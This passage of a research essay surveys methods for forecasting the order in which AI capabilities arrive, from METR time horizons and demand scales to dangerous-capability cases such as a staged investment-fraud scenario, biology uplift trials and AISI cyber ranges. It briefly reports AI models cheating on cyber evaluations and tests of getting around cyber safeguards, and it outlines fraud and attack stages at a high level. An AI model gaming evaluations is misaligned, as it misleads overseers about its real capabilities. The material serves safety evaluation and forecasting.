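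The average task had a messiness score of 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, so we can't tell from their data how much messiness would delay AI success at a task like that. They chose the features partly because they thought models struggled with them, which probably exaggerates the measured effect of messiness. Still, between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks of under an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both the messier and less messy halves.

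How long a task takes also depends on who does it. METR gave several real problems from its own software to both the code's maintainers and outside contractors. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One problem, which required simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes. The AI models failed at it in all of their roughly 30 attempts. Across all the problems, the models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

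This is a large source of forecasting error. At 207 days per doubling, a factor of 5 to 18 moves a task's date by 16 to 28 months. A forecaster who asks experienced staff how long their work takes will therefore predict a date that is much too early, especially if the work relies on years of familiarity with one organisation, so a newcomer's time is a better guide.

### Two ten-minute tasks

Sorting by length works worst when the tasks come from different domains. In July 2025, METR estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks and found that the horizons differed by a factor of more than 100. The best models had horizons of an hour or more on many coding and reasoning benchmarks, but only about two minutes on benchmarks that involve operating websites and desktop programs.

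Suppose one ten-minute task is to fix a fault in a script and another is to rearrange a chart in an unfamiliar drawing program using a mouse. Sorting by length ranks them equally, but a model with a horizon of 60 minutes for code and 2 minutes for operating a screen, and the same β as before, has an 82% chance of fixing the script and a 20% chance of rearranging the chart. If both horizons double every seven months, the model won't have a 50% chance of rearranging the chart for another 16 months.

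The forecast can also put two tasks in the wrong order. One of METR's tasks, writing a program that converts data from one format to another, took professionals 56 minutes. The model would already have about an even chance of doing this, so the capability would arrive well before the ability to do the ten-minute chart task.

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) found a likely reason for the difference. The study compared 48 human workers with four AI agents on 16 tasks, including designing a logo and a web page. The agents wrote programs for nearly everything, even visual work that people did by looking and clicking. The time a person spends dragging shapes is therefore a poor measure of how much work the task takes an agent. Ten minutes of clicking might take the agent a few lines of code, or the task may be out of reach if the agent can't write a program for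 it.

A forecaster could use a separate horizon for each domain and rank tasks by their length divided by their domain's horizon. This would correct the example, but someone has to measure each horizon first. That isn't possible in a domain where systems fail at every task, because there are no successes to fit a curve to.

In some domains, a task's length barely predicts whether AI succeeds. When METR tried the method on questions about videos, it found a low correlation between human time and AI success, and doubted whether the horizon was a sound measure there. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found that human time was a weak predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. METR's high correlation may therefore be due partly to its use of software tasks.

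### Minutes against commands

Even within METR's software tasks, length barely predicts difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line between log time and difficulty with a flexible curve shared by all the AI systems, and the curve was nearly flat over that range. Sorting a 3-minute task before a 25-minute one is therefore little better than guessing. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was also much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

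The way METR timed people may explain some of this. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Those minutes lengthen a task without making it much harder for a machine.

METR had already tried flexible curves in its research notes, but the curves predicted no better than straight lines. Nguyen and Fithian think this was because METR fitted a separate curve for each system. Their curve, which is shared across systems, was more accurate than the straight-line version on all 12 of their measures. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. METR has always described a horizon as relative to a set of tasks and the people who did them, and has more confidence in the trend than in any one model's horizon.

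In *TerminalWorld*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared length with another possible measure of task difficulty. They built tasks from software developers' recordings of themselves typing commands into a computer, and ran eight models on 200 of them. For each task, they had the duration of the recording and the number of commands in the reference solution.

The number of commands predicted pass rates more clearly than the length of the recording did. Tasks with more than 20 commands had pass rates of 25% to 41% at every recording length, and the lowest rate was for tasks that people had completed in under a minute. Tasks with one to five commands had a pass rate of 51% even when the recording lasted more than three minutes. This is because a person's time includes waiting. Someone who starts a long calculation and watches it run uses many minutes but makes few decisions, and a machine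 only has to issue the right command and wait too.

This is good evidence that the number of correct steps matters more than the number of minutes, but it isn't a fair test of METR's measure. The recordings were mostly planned demonstrations by people who already knew the answer, whereas METR timed people who had to work it out. Many of the recordings were also only a few minutes long, and among METR's tasks, small differences in length don't mean much. Success also didn't fall steadily as the number of commands rose. Some tasks with 6 to 10 commands had a pass rate of 71%, compared with 51% for tasks with fewer commands.

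The number of commands a task takes, like the number of minutes, relates to difficulty differently in different domains. Software building and testing tasks averaged 16.7 commands, and the models passed 78% of them. Scripting and automation tasks averaged 13.3 commands, but the models passed only 39%. Commands can also be counted only for tasks that have a known solution on a computer, so a forecaster can't use this measure for most of the work that O\*NET describes.

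For that wider range of work, there are only ratings. In *The Delegation Divide*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) had two language models judge which of O\*NET's 18,796 tasks a person could hand over completely to an AI agent. Few tasks qualified, and the share that did was highest among tasks that take a person about 12 minutes. It would have been highest among the shortest tasks if shorter work were simply easier. Perhaps many very short tasks are physical or face-to-face, such as handing a customer their change. These ratings are language models' judgements, not tests of what agents can do, but they are another reason not to rank a mixed list of tasks by length alone.

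Timing people also takes a lot of work. METR used more than 800 attempts, which took over 2,500 hours. *BRIDGE* (2026) instead proposes estimating a task's difficulty from how well AI models do on it and converting that into human time. This could help describe a new benchmark, but it is much less useful for predicting which capabilities will arrive next, because if every model fails at a task, their results show that it is hard but not how hard.

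### Eighteen demands instead of one

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates each question on 18 demand scales. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and one covers how unusual the question is. The last is the logarithm of the time a competent person needs, which is the single feature METR uses.

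Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. For example, one well-known puzzle asks where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was out. It might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with numbers.

The researchers used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales. On a sample that five people also rated, its ratings correlated with their agreed ratings at 0.86 on average. The researchers then ran 15 language models on all the questions and gave each model an ability level on each of the 18 scales. A model's ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, on questions where no other demand is higher. One large Llama model, for example, had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. A model's profile of abilities serves much the same purpose as METR's horizon.

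The researchers trained a separate statistical model for each language model to predict its success on new questions. Each statistical model used only the 18 ratings and a figure for how hard the answer is to guess. The researchers compared these models with two predictors that used the text of the question, one based on word embeddings and the other a Llama model they had trained to predict success.

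The table gives the area under the curve for each predictor. As with Frey and Osborne's classifier, this is the chance that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Test questions | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Trained Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same tasks as the training questions | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
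| From tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| From benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings had no advantage over the Llama model. They did better on unfamiliar tasks, especially when whole benchmarks were left out of the training data. The probabilities predicted from the ratings were also more accurate. On the left-out benchmarks, they were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the Llama model. This is probably because the text-based predictors had learned the style of particular benchmarks, while the ratings describe features of tasks that also apply to new benchmarks.

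The 0.75 for unseen benchmarks becomes about 0.5 when converted to tau, which is the share of correctly ranked pairs minus the share of wrongly ranked ones. The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 scored 0.26 to 0.37 on their 32 milestones, but their task was much harder. They were forecasting systems that didn't exist, while the predictor based on demand ratings used the same language model's results on thousands of other questions.

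The ratings were also less reliable for o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason before answering. Forecasters care most about this kind of model. On unseen benchmarks, the figure for o1 fell from 0.85 to 0.71, while the figure for GPT-4o fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues think the benchmarks contained too few questions hard enough to reveal what the strongest models couldn't do.

### Which of two hard questions comes first?

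Tasks can be ranked by how long they take humans, but scoring them on 18 separate demands doesn't produce a single ranking. If one question demands less than another on some scales and no more on any, AI should be able to answer it first. For other pairs, the order depends on which abilities improve fastest.

Suppose a model has an ability of 4 in both scientific knowledge and logic. One question demands level 5 knowledge and level 2 logic, and another demands the reverse. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while models that reason step by step were much better at logic and mathematics. The next model will therefore probably answer the knowledge question first if developers make it larger, and the logic question first if they train it to reason, even though the questions are the same in both cases.

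Demand scales improve on the 2017 suitability criteria, which treated long chains of reasoning as a lasting obstacle. A forecaster can keep a task's rating for reasoning and update the estimate of the model's ability. But the forecaster still has to predict how 18 abilities will grow, and the study tested only whether the ratings predict what existing models can do on new questions. Testing the ratings on tasks that no current system can do, as proposed earlier for exposure scores, would show whether they also predict the order in which capabilities arrive.

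The scales would also need to cover more kinds of work. The first version applies only to text, so it could help order translation and mathematics but not place either relative to a robotics task such as cleaning a house.

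## Turning task features into a forecast of a dangerous capability

Researchers have mostly tested task features on exam questions, software faults and office work. To forecast a dangerous capability, a forecaster has to extrapolate from these tasks to one that few people have tried and that nobody should test for real. Suppose the capability is running an investment fraud without human help. The forecast would take six steps.

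1. State the capability as tasks with a pass condition. "AI can commit fraud" is too vague to score. A better condition is that the system takes $10,000 in play money from volunteers within 30 days, in a test with a realistic imitation of a bank.
2. Divide it into stages that each end in something a judge can observe. The fraud might have eight: set up a false company, build its website, find targets, get replies, keep up a conversation for weeks, persuade someone to pay, get the payment past the bank's checks, and move the money before the bank freezes it.
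3. Score each stage's features, such as how many examples exist, how cheaply a program can check the result, and how long a newcomer would need. The raters shouldn't see how current models do at the stages, or they may adjust their scores to fit.
4. Use harmless tasks with known results to estimate how strongly each feature affects success. Here these could include sales conversations and opening a bank account for a real company.
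5. Combine the stages into a probability for the whole capability.
6. Publish the forecast with a date for scoring it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, because nobody can tell how well calibrated a method is without them.

### Learning from harmless tasks

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, show how the fourth step can work. From records of which AI agents solved which coding tasks, they estimated an ability θ for each agent and a difficulty β for each task:

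P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

An agent has a 50% chance of success when its ability equals the task's difficulty, β, and an 88% chance when its ability is two units higher. A language model scored each task on 15 features, including how easy the result is to verify and how much specialist knowledge the task requires, and a regression predicted β from these scores. On all four benchmarks, this method predicted success on new tasks better than the agents' average success rates did. But the scores relied partly on each task's reference solution and tests, and a dangerous stage may have neither.

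Tasks that test a dangerous capability also lie outside the set that the regression learned from. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) measured how much this matters on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.40 with actual difficulty when the regression had been trained on other tasks from the same benchmark, but only 0.23 when it hadn't. Those correlations correspond to ordering roughly 64% and 58% of pairs of tasks correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the features measured language models' uncertainty about text describing the task, so a good rubric might predict difficulty better.

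They also found that a predictor can score well on area under the curve, the metric Ge and colleagues used, without distinguishing easy tasks from hard ones. A predictor that gave every task the same difficulty still scored about 0.72, because stronger agents succeed more often whatever the task. Rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty is a better test of whether a method puts tasks in the right order.

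Since predictions transfer poorly, the harmless tasks should be as similar to the dangerous ones as possible. For cyber-offence, they could be defensive tasks like the 250 in *CWE-bench* (2026). The same kind of curve predicts that the strongest agent would fail more than half the time on 66 of these, so a forecast could still be tested on later models.

### Combining the stages

If all eight stages must succeed and their failures are independent, the chance of completing the whole is the product of the stage rates.

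| Success rate at each stage | Chance of completing all eight |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 6% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 98% | 85% |

Evaluators who test only the whole capability would see almost no successes while the success rate at each stage rises from 50% to 70%. A further rise to 90% would take the overall rate from 6% to 43%. The capability would seem to appear suddenly even though its parts had improved steadily.

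Multiplying the stage probabilities also magnifies errors in the difficulty estimates. If a model's ability is two units above the estimated difficulty of each of the eight stages, its estimated overall chance is 36%. The true chance is 8% if every stage is one unit harder than estimated and 68% if every stage is one unit easier, so a forecast should give a range.

Testing each stage from a clean start can make the whole task look easier than it is. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), models looked up numbers and kept a running total. One model was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 steps. Earlier mistakes in the conversation made later ones more likely. Models trained to reason before answering did not show this effect, so it may matter less for newer systems.

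Retries raise the chance of completing the whole task. Suppose a task has eight stages, each with a 90% success rate, and the system can try each stage twice without losing its progress. Each stage then succeeds 99% of the time, and the whole task succeeds 92% of the time. If a failure instead sends the system back to the beginning, two attempts at the whole task give it a 68% chance.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to a published evaluation in which Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten attempts at each of four stages. If every failure erases all progress, one can conclude from these results, with 97.5% confidence, that a model has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 185 attempts at individual stages. If the model keeps its progress, the same results support that conclusion for only ten attempts.

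Both calculations assume that failures are independent. Suppose instead that in 10% of campaigns one hidden cause, such as a missing software tool, makes the system fail at every stage, and that in all other campaigns the system succeeds at every stage. Each stage still has a 90% success rate, but so does the whole campaign, and retries don't help because the tool is still missing. Repeated attempts at METR's tasks usually had the same result, so retries probably help less than the simple formula implies.

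The overall success rate for a single attempt can't exceed the rate at its weakest stage. If seven stages succeed 99% of the time and one succeeds 20% of the time, the overall rate is 19%. Perfecting the other seven would raise the overall rate only to 20%, while improving the weak stage to 60% would raise it to 56%. A capability's place in the order therefore depends mostly on its weakest stage, which averaging the features of all eight would obscure. However, each stage's rate first has to be adjusted for retries. A fraudster can write to thousands of people, so a 1% reply rate may be no obstacle, but the bank's checks may allow only one try.

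In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks modelled on the process of making a virus. All had internet access, and 77 of them, chosen at random, could also use language models. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 monitored steps. The exception was completing molecular cloning, for which the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials. Only four people in the AI group finished the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 people without AI. With so few finishers, AI could still have more than doubled the completion rate, but help with the easier steps wasn't enough for most people to finish the sequence.

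### Why dangerous tasks are harder to forecast

Forecasters have few realistic results to learn from. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that realistic evaluations are often slow and expensive, and may themselves create security risks. These drawbacks are the reason for using harmless substitutes.

Existing results may understate what models can do because testers haven't given them good instructions, suitable tools or enough computing time, a problem researchers call under-elicitation. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with simple tools on a benchmark of real software faults, and it fixed about 33% of them. The best public system built on the same model fixed 62%. They forecast that AI would reach 90% in March 2026 with the best tools and in January 2028 with simple ones, so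 testing with simple tools could delay a predicted date by almost two years. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often have limited access, information and time. This makes them especially likely to underestimate a model.

Under-elicitation can change the order as well as the dates. If developers have spent years building tools for software work and little time on another field, software will seem further ahead than it would if both fields had received equal effort.

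People also respond to dangerous capabilities. A bank that notices automated fraud will add checks, which makes a stage of the fraud harder even though the AI hasn't changed. Criminals may then pay a person to do that stage. The pass condition should therefore specify which defences are in place and how much human help the system may have.

Finally, a capable model doesn't necessarily lead to harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median was 1.25%, falling to 0.4% if AI companies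 prevented misuse and DNA suppliers screened their orders. These are opinions about rare events, but they suggest that the harm from a given capability could depend heavily on defences.

### Two opposite errors about biology

Most participants in that study expected AI to match the top virologists on the test only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

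Forecasters made the opposite mistake about the laboratory trial, overestimating the AI group's success. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results before they were known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would finish the core sequence, but only 5% did. Virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40%, while forecasters with strong track records in other subjects predicted 16%.

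Task features are consistent with both results. The virology test consists of questions with answers that experts can check, whereas the trial required people to carry out long procedures by hand and could stop them at any of several stages. Even the simple rule that screen-based work comes before manual work would have put the test first. This explanation comes after the fact, but a forecaster could have scored both tasks on these features beforehand.

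Whether a forecast came true also depends on the pass condition. *AI and biological risk* predicted that AI would be able to support novices in acquiring biological weapons by late 2025. OpenAI uses a similar criterion, whether a model gives people with basic training meaningfully better assistance, and Epoch AI judged that GPT-5.2 seemed to meet it by the end of that year. In the trial, models from mid-2025 made no detectable difference to how many novices finished the work. GPT-5.2 was newer than those models, but supporting novices is also a different standard from increasing the number who finish, and a forecast can't be scored unless it's clear which standard applies.

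### Trends as a rival to task features

Pimpale and colleagues' own forecasts use model ratings instead of task features. They fitted a straight line to the ratings that the best models received over time on a website where people vote between two models' answers, then used an S-shaped curve to convert ratings into benchmark scores. In tests on past data, the typical error for leading models was about 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores directly from release dates.

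Their forecasts for January 2026 can now be compared with the best scores at the end of 2025 and with the median forecasts from a separate survey of 421 people. Epoch AI reports both the scores and the survey forecasts.

| Benchmark | Trend forecast, simple tools | Trend forecast, best tools | Survey median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 54% | 87% | 88% | 81% |
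| Cybench (security competitions) | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research; experts score 1) | 0.73 | – | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The actual RE-Bench score covers only five of its seven tasks. With the best tools, the trend forecast was 6 points too high for software and 16 too low for security. It also predicted that AI would reach the experts' level on RE-Bench around December 2026, a year later than it actually happened. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might underestimate progress, because they fitted it mostly to models from before reasoning training became common.

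The forecast did worse on the order of the two percentage scores. It predicted that software would lead security by 21 points, but security finished one point ahead. Under-elicitation probably contributed, since Pimpale and colleagues noted that developers had put far less effort into Cybench. A forecaster using task features might have predicted closer scores because a program can check both kinds of task, though this suggestion benefits from hindsight.

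Trends give dates, but they require a benchmark on which models already have some success. Task features can rank tasks that every model fails, but the ranking has no dates and, on Krsteski and Meyer's evidence, may be only slightly better than guessing in a new field. A forecaster can combine the two in the formula from Ge and colleagues, using a trend to predict how ability θ will grow and features to estimate each stage's difficulty β. An error in the trend then shifts all the predicted dates, while errors in the features change the predicted order.

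*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes another combination, using a new model's scores on several public benchmarks to predict how much it would help people cause harm. This requires results from many earlier studies of such help. Each study can take months, so there are probably still too few to show which benchmarks matter.

### What an order adds to early-warning tests

AI developers' safety frameworks call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches certain capability thresholds, and developers use early-warning tests to judge whether a model is approaching one. The results are often unclear. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, some developers have said they could not rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities in their models. A test also stops being informative once models pass all of it. The blogger thezvi, in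 *Claude Opus 5*, complained that this had happened to Anthropic's autonomy tests, leaving the company to rely on its general impressions.

Developers could use a forecast of the order to see which stages models are likely to still fail after passing the current tests, and build the next test in time. The forecast would also show which defences are most urgent. If the fraud forecast puts persuading people before getting past a bank's checks, models' success in harmless sales conversations would be a signal to strengthen those checks while getting past them is still the stage models are worst at.

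## Forecasting cyber-offence

Cyber-offence means finding and exploiting weaknesses in other people's computer systems. It is a better test of this kind of forecast than fraud because researchers have timed people on many of the tasks and tested AI models on them under controlled conditions. We can therefore check a predicted order against results for most parts of an attack, but not yet for the part where live defenders respond.

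### The fastest human team as a yardstick

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) uses 40 tasks from four professional-level capture-the-flag competitions. In these contests, teams look for a weakness in a purpose-built system and prove they exploited it by retrieving a hidden string of text, the flag. The paper measures a task's difficulty by its first-solve time, the time the fastest team took in the original contest. These times ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

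Cybench gave eight models one attempt at each of 40 tasks, with a limit of 15 steps. Between them, the models solved 73% of the tasks that the fastest human team had solved in 11 minutes or less, and none that took longer. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5% of all the tasks. The wide range of times makes prediction easier, as it does with METR's tasks, but few measures would have produced such a sharp boundary.

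The models could often do parts of tasks that they couldn't finish. Zhang and colleagues divided each task into a series of smaller questions, such as which file contains the weakness. OpenAI's o1-preview got the highest score on these questions, 47%, but solved only 10% of the tasks without the questions to guide it. When given the questions, GPT-4o finished a task that had taken the fastest team 52 minutes.

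By the end of 2025, the best Cybench score was 82%. Scoring that high requires solving most of the tasks above the 11-minute line, so models solved the tasks in roughly the order that human times implied. According to RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, the harder contest tasks were very difficult for novices and technical users who had eight hours and chatbots from August 2025. People with no cyber expertise can now solve all of those tasks with AI agents.

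### Time horizons for offensive tasks

In *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) applied METR's time-horizon method to five sets of offensive tasks. The best models had a 50% chance of success on tasks that take an expert six minutes, and this horizon had doubled about every five months. It is much shorter than the 110 minutes METR found for o3 on software tasks.

Part of the gap may come from how human completion times were estimated. Peters had based many estimates on Cybench's first-solve times, and agreed with a commenter that this could have lowered the horizons considerably. The fastest team in a contest finishes sooner than a typical expert would, so using its time makes the task seem shorter. AI 2027's *Security Forecast* instead measures task length by the time a team of five top professionals would need. A one-hour task on that scale could take a single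 expert much longer.

A later study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, involved ten professional security experts. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, quotes its 50% horizon for the best models as 3.2 hours. That is 32 times Peters's figure, or five doublings, but at the doubling time Lyptus found for recent models, fewer than two doublings would fit in the roughly nine months between the reports. Most of the difference must therefore come from the choice of tasks, human completion times and computing budgets, so forecasters shouldn't combine horizons from different studies into one trend.

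The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous capabilities, uses a stricter standard of 80% success. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimated doubling time fell by almost half in three months. The Lyptus figures in the table come from The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

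| Estimate | Success rate | Period covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | 50% | About five years to mid-2025 | 5 months |
| Lyptus Research | 50% | Since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research | 50% | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | Not stated | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months |

Two models released soon afterwards, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, performed well above both AISI trends. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks, which take experts at least eight hours, on every attempt. AISI can therefore no longer use those tasks to measure how much further the horizon extends, and it has few human completion times for them.

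AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Without the limit, models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon. In AISI's study of longer attacks, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, performance rose with computing power and showed no sign of levelling off. The date a cyber capability arrives therefore depends on how much computing power the tester allows.

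A flag is easy to check, but a model may get it without using the skill the test is supposed to measure. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. High scores can therefore overstate a capability, while scores obtained under tight token limits can understate it.

Software tasks may be a useful, harmless proxy for offensive tasks. AISI calculates that METR's software time horizon has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to AISI's own estimate of 4.7 months for cyber tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees growing cyber ability increasingly as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. If so, a sudden improvement in ordinary software work is a reason to rerun cyber tests, even if the developer has not trained the model for cyber tasks.

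### Where in an attack AI saves the most

A time horizon treats an attack as a single amount of work. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) instead divides an attack into seven stages and examines where AI could reduce an attacker's costs most. The Google DeepMind study draws on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks.

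Ten security experts at Google estimated how much work a colleague of median skill would need to repeat each stage of 13 major attacks without AI. The researchers called a stage a bottleneck if it required at least 10% of an attack's total resources.

| Stage | Average share of resources | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation (preparing the tools) | 36% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance (learning about the target) | 19% | 7 |
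| Actions on objectives (such as stealing data) | 18% | 5 |
| Exploitation (using a weakness) | 10% | 4 |
| Delivery (getting the tools to the target) | 8% | 4 |
| Command and control (directing machines from outside) | 6% | 3 |
| Installation (keeping a foothold) | 3% | 2 |

If AI fully automated weaponisation, the average attack would take 36% less work. Fully automating installation would reduce the work by only 3%, however impressive the technical achievement. The table therefore ranks stages by how much work their automation would remove. It would predict the order in which AI capabilities arrive only if developers made the most progress on the stages that take the most work.

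The study's test results imply a different order. Rodriguez and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges, and it solved 11. It solved 40% of the challenges on operational security, which includes avoiding detection, 30% on developing malicious software, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting weaknesses. A forecaster who expected the strongest skills to mature first would have put operational security first and exploiting weaknesses last.

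By September 2026 the order was nearly the reverse. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% both on finding and exploiting weaknesses in self-contained challenges and on simulated network attacks. It scored 52% on evasion, where the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, supplied the 2025 challenges, but the two sets of challenges were different.

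The 2025 percentages also came from very few challenges. They match 6 successes in 15, 3 in 10, 1 in 9 and 1 in 16, so a few easy evasion challenges could have produced the whole pattern. Rodriguez and colleagues suggested that Gemini did better at operational security because those challenges relied less on long sequences of error-free commands. Later models make fewer such errors, which would have removed that advantage.

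The ranking by cost was more accurate. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* describes consistent progress in vulnerability research, exploit development and the repeated probing of complex systems, where a shortage of specialists had long limited attackers. Much of this work belongs to the expensive preparation stage, but it is also easy to check, so the result doesn't show that cost determined the order.

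Criminals have used AI for less advanced work. In September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that AI mainly made attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent. This fits the 2025 study's judgement that AI would at first increase the speed and scale of attacks. It is also another case in which AI capabilities came into use in a different order from the one in which they arrived.

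### From a weak network to a hardened one

An attack on a company requires many steps in a row, so AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and no defenders. The attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

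In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. A newer version of the same model later succeeded in 6 of 10. If every step carried the same independent risk of failure, the success rate per step would be 96.3% for the first version and 98.4% for the newer one, so an improvement of about two percentage points per step would double the overall success rate.

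The newer version was also the first model to solve Cooling Tower, AISI's other early range, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower has only seven steps, so ranking the two ranges by number of steps would have predicted the wrong order. AISI decides what counts as a step, and an industrial step may involve more work or less familiar equipment.

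AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run.

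| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Without human help, the models carried out original security research, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. The jump from no successes to complete success is consistent with the need to succeed at every stage of a long task, which can make the ability to finish one seem to arrive suddenly.

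Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) explains that the network had automated protection on its machines but no people or AI systems responding to alerts. A setup error gave the models better starting access than AISI had intended, so they could skip part of the break-in. The network was small, had no real users and lacked one standard security feature.

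AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards. In public use, a model would refuse many of the requests involved. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The range results therefore show when a capability arrived, but give little indication of how easily the public could use it.

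### What a forecaster could have predicted in 2023

A forecaster in 2023 could have scored offensive tasks on three features: how easily a program can check success, how easily developers can simulate the setting, and how long the task takes an expert. The rule that AI can do screen-based work before manual work would not have helped to order these tasks, because they all happen on a computer.

| Task | How a system learns whether it succeeded | Practice setting | Result by December 2026 |
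|---|---|---|---|
| Find and exploit a planted weakness | At once, from the flag | Cheap to copy | Short tasks solved by 2024, most contest tasks by the end of 2025 |
| Take over a small, undefended network | From progress along the way | Takes some effort to build | First solved in April 2026 |
| Take over a hardened network with nobody responding | From progress, but after much more research | Took AISI five months to build | Solved in every completed run by two models |
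| Take over a network while defenders respond | Late or never, because defenders may hide what they know | Needs realistic defenders | No comparable test yet |

The features predict that AI will solve the tasks in the order of the rows, and it did solve the first three in that order. Zero Energy, in the third row, would have been solved later than The Last Ones regardless of difficulty, because AISI built it only after a model had solved The Last Ones. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, although the earlier GPT-5.5 had solved The Last Ones, which suggests that Zero Energy is harder for AI.

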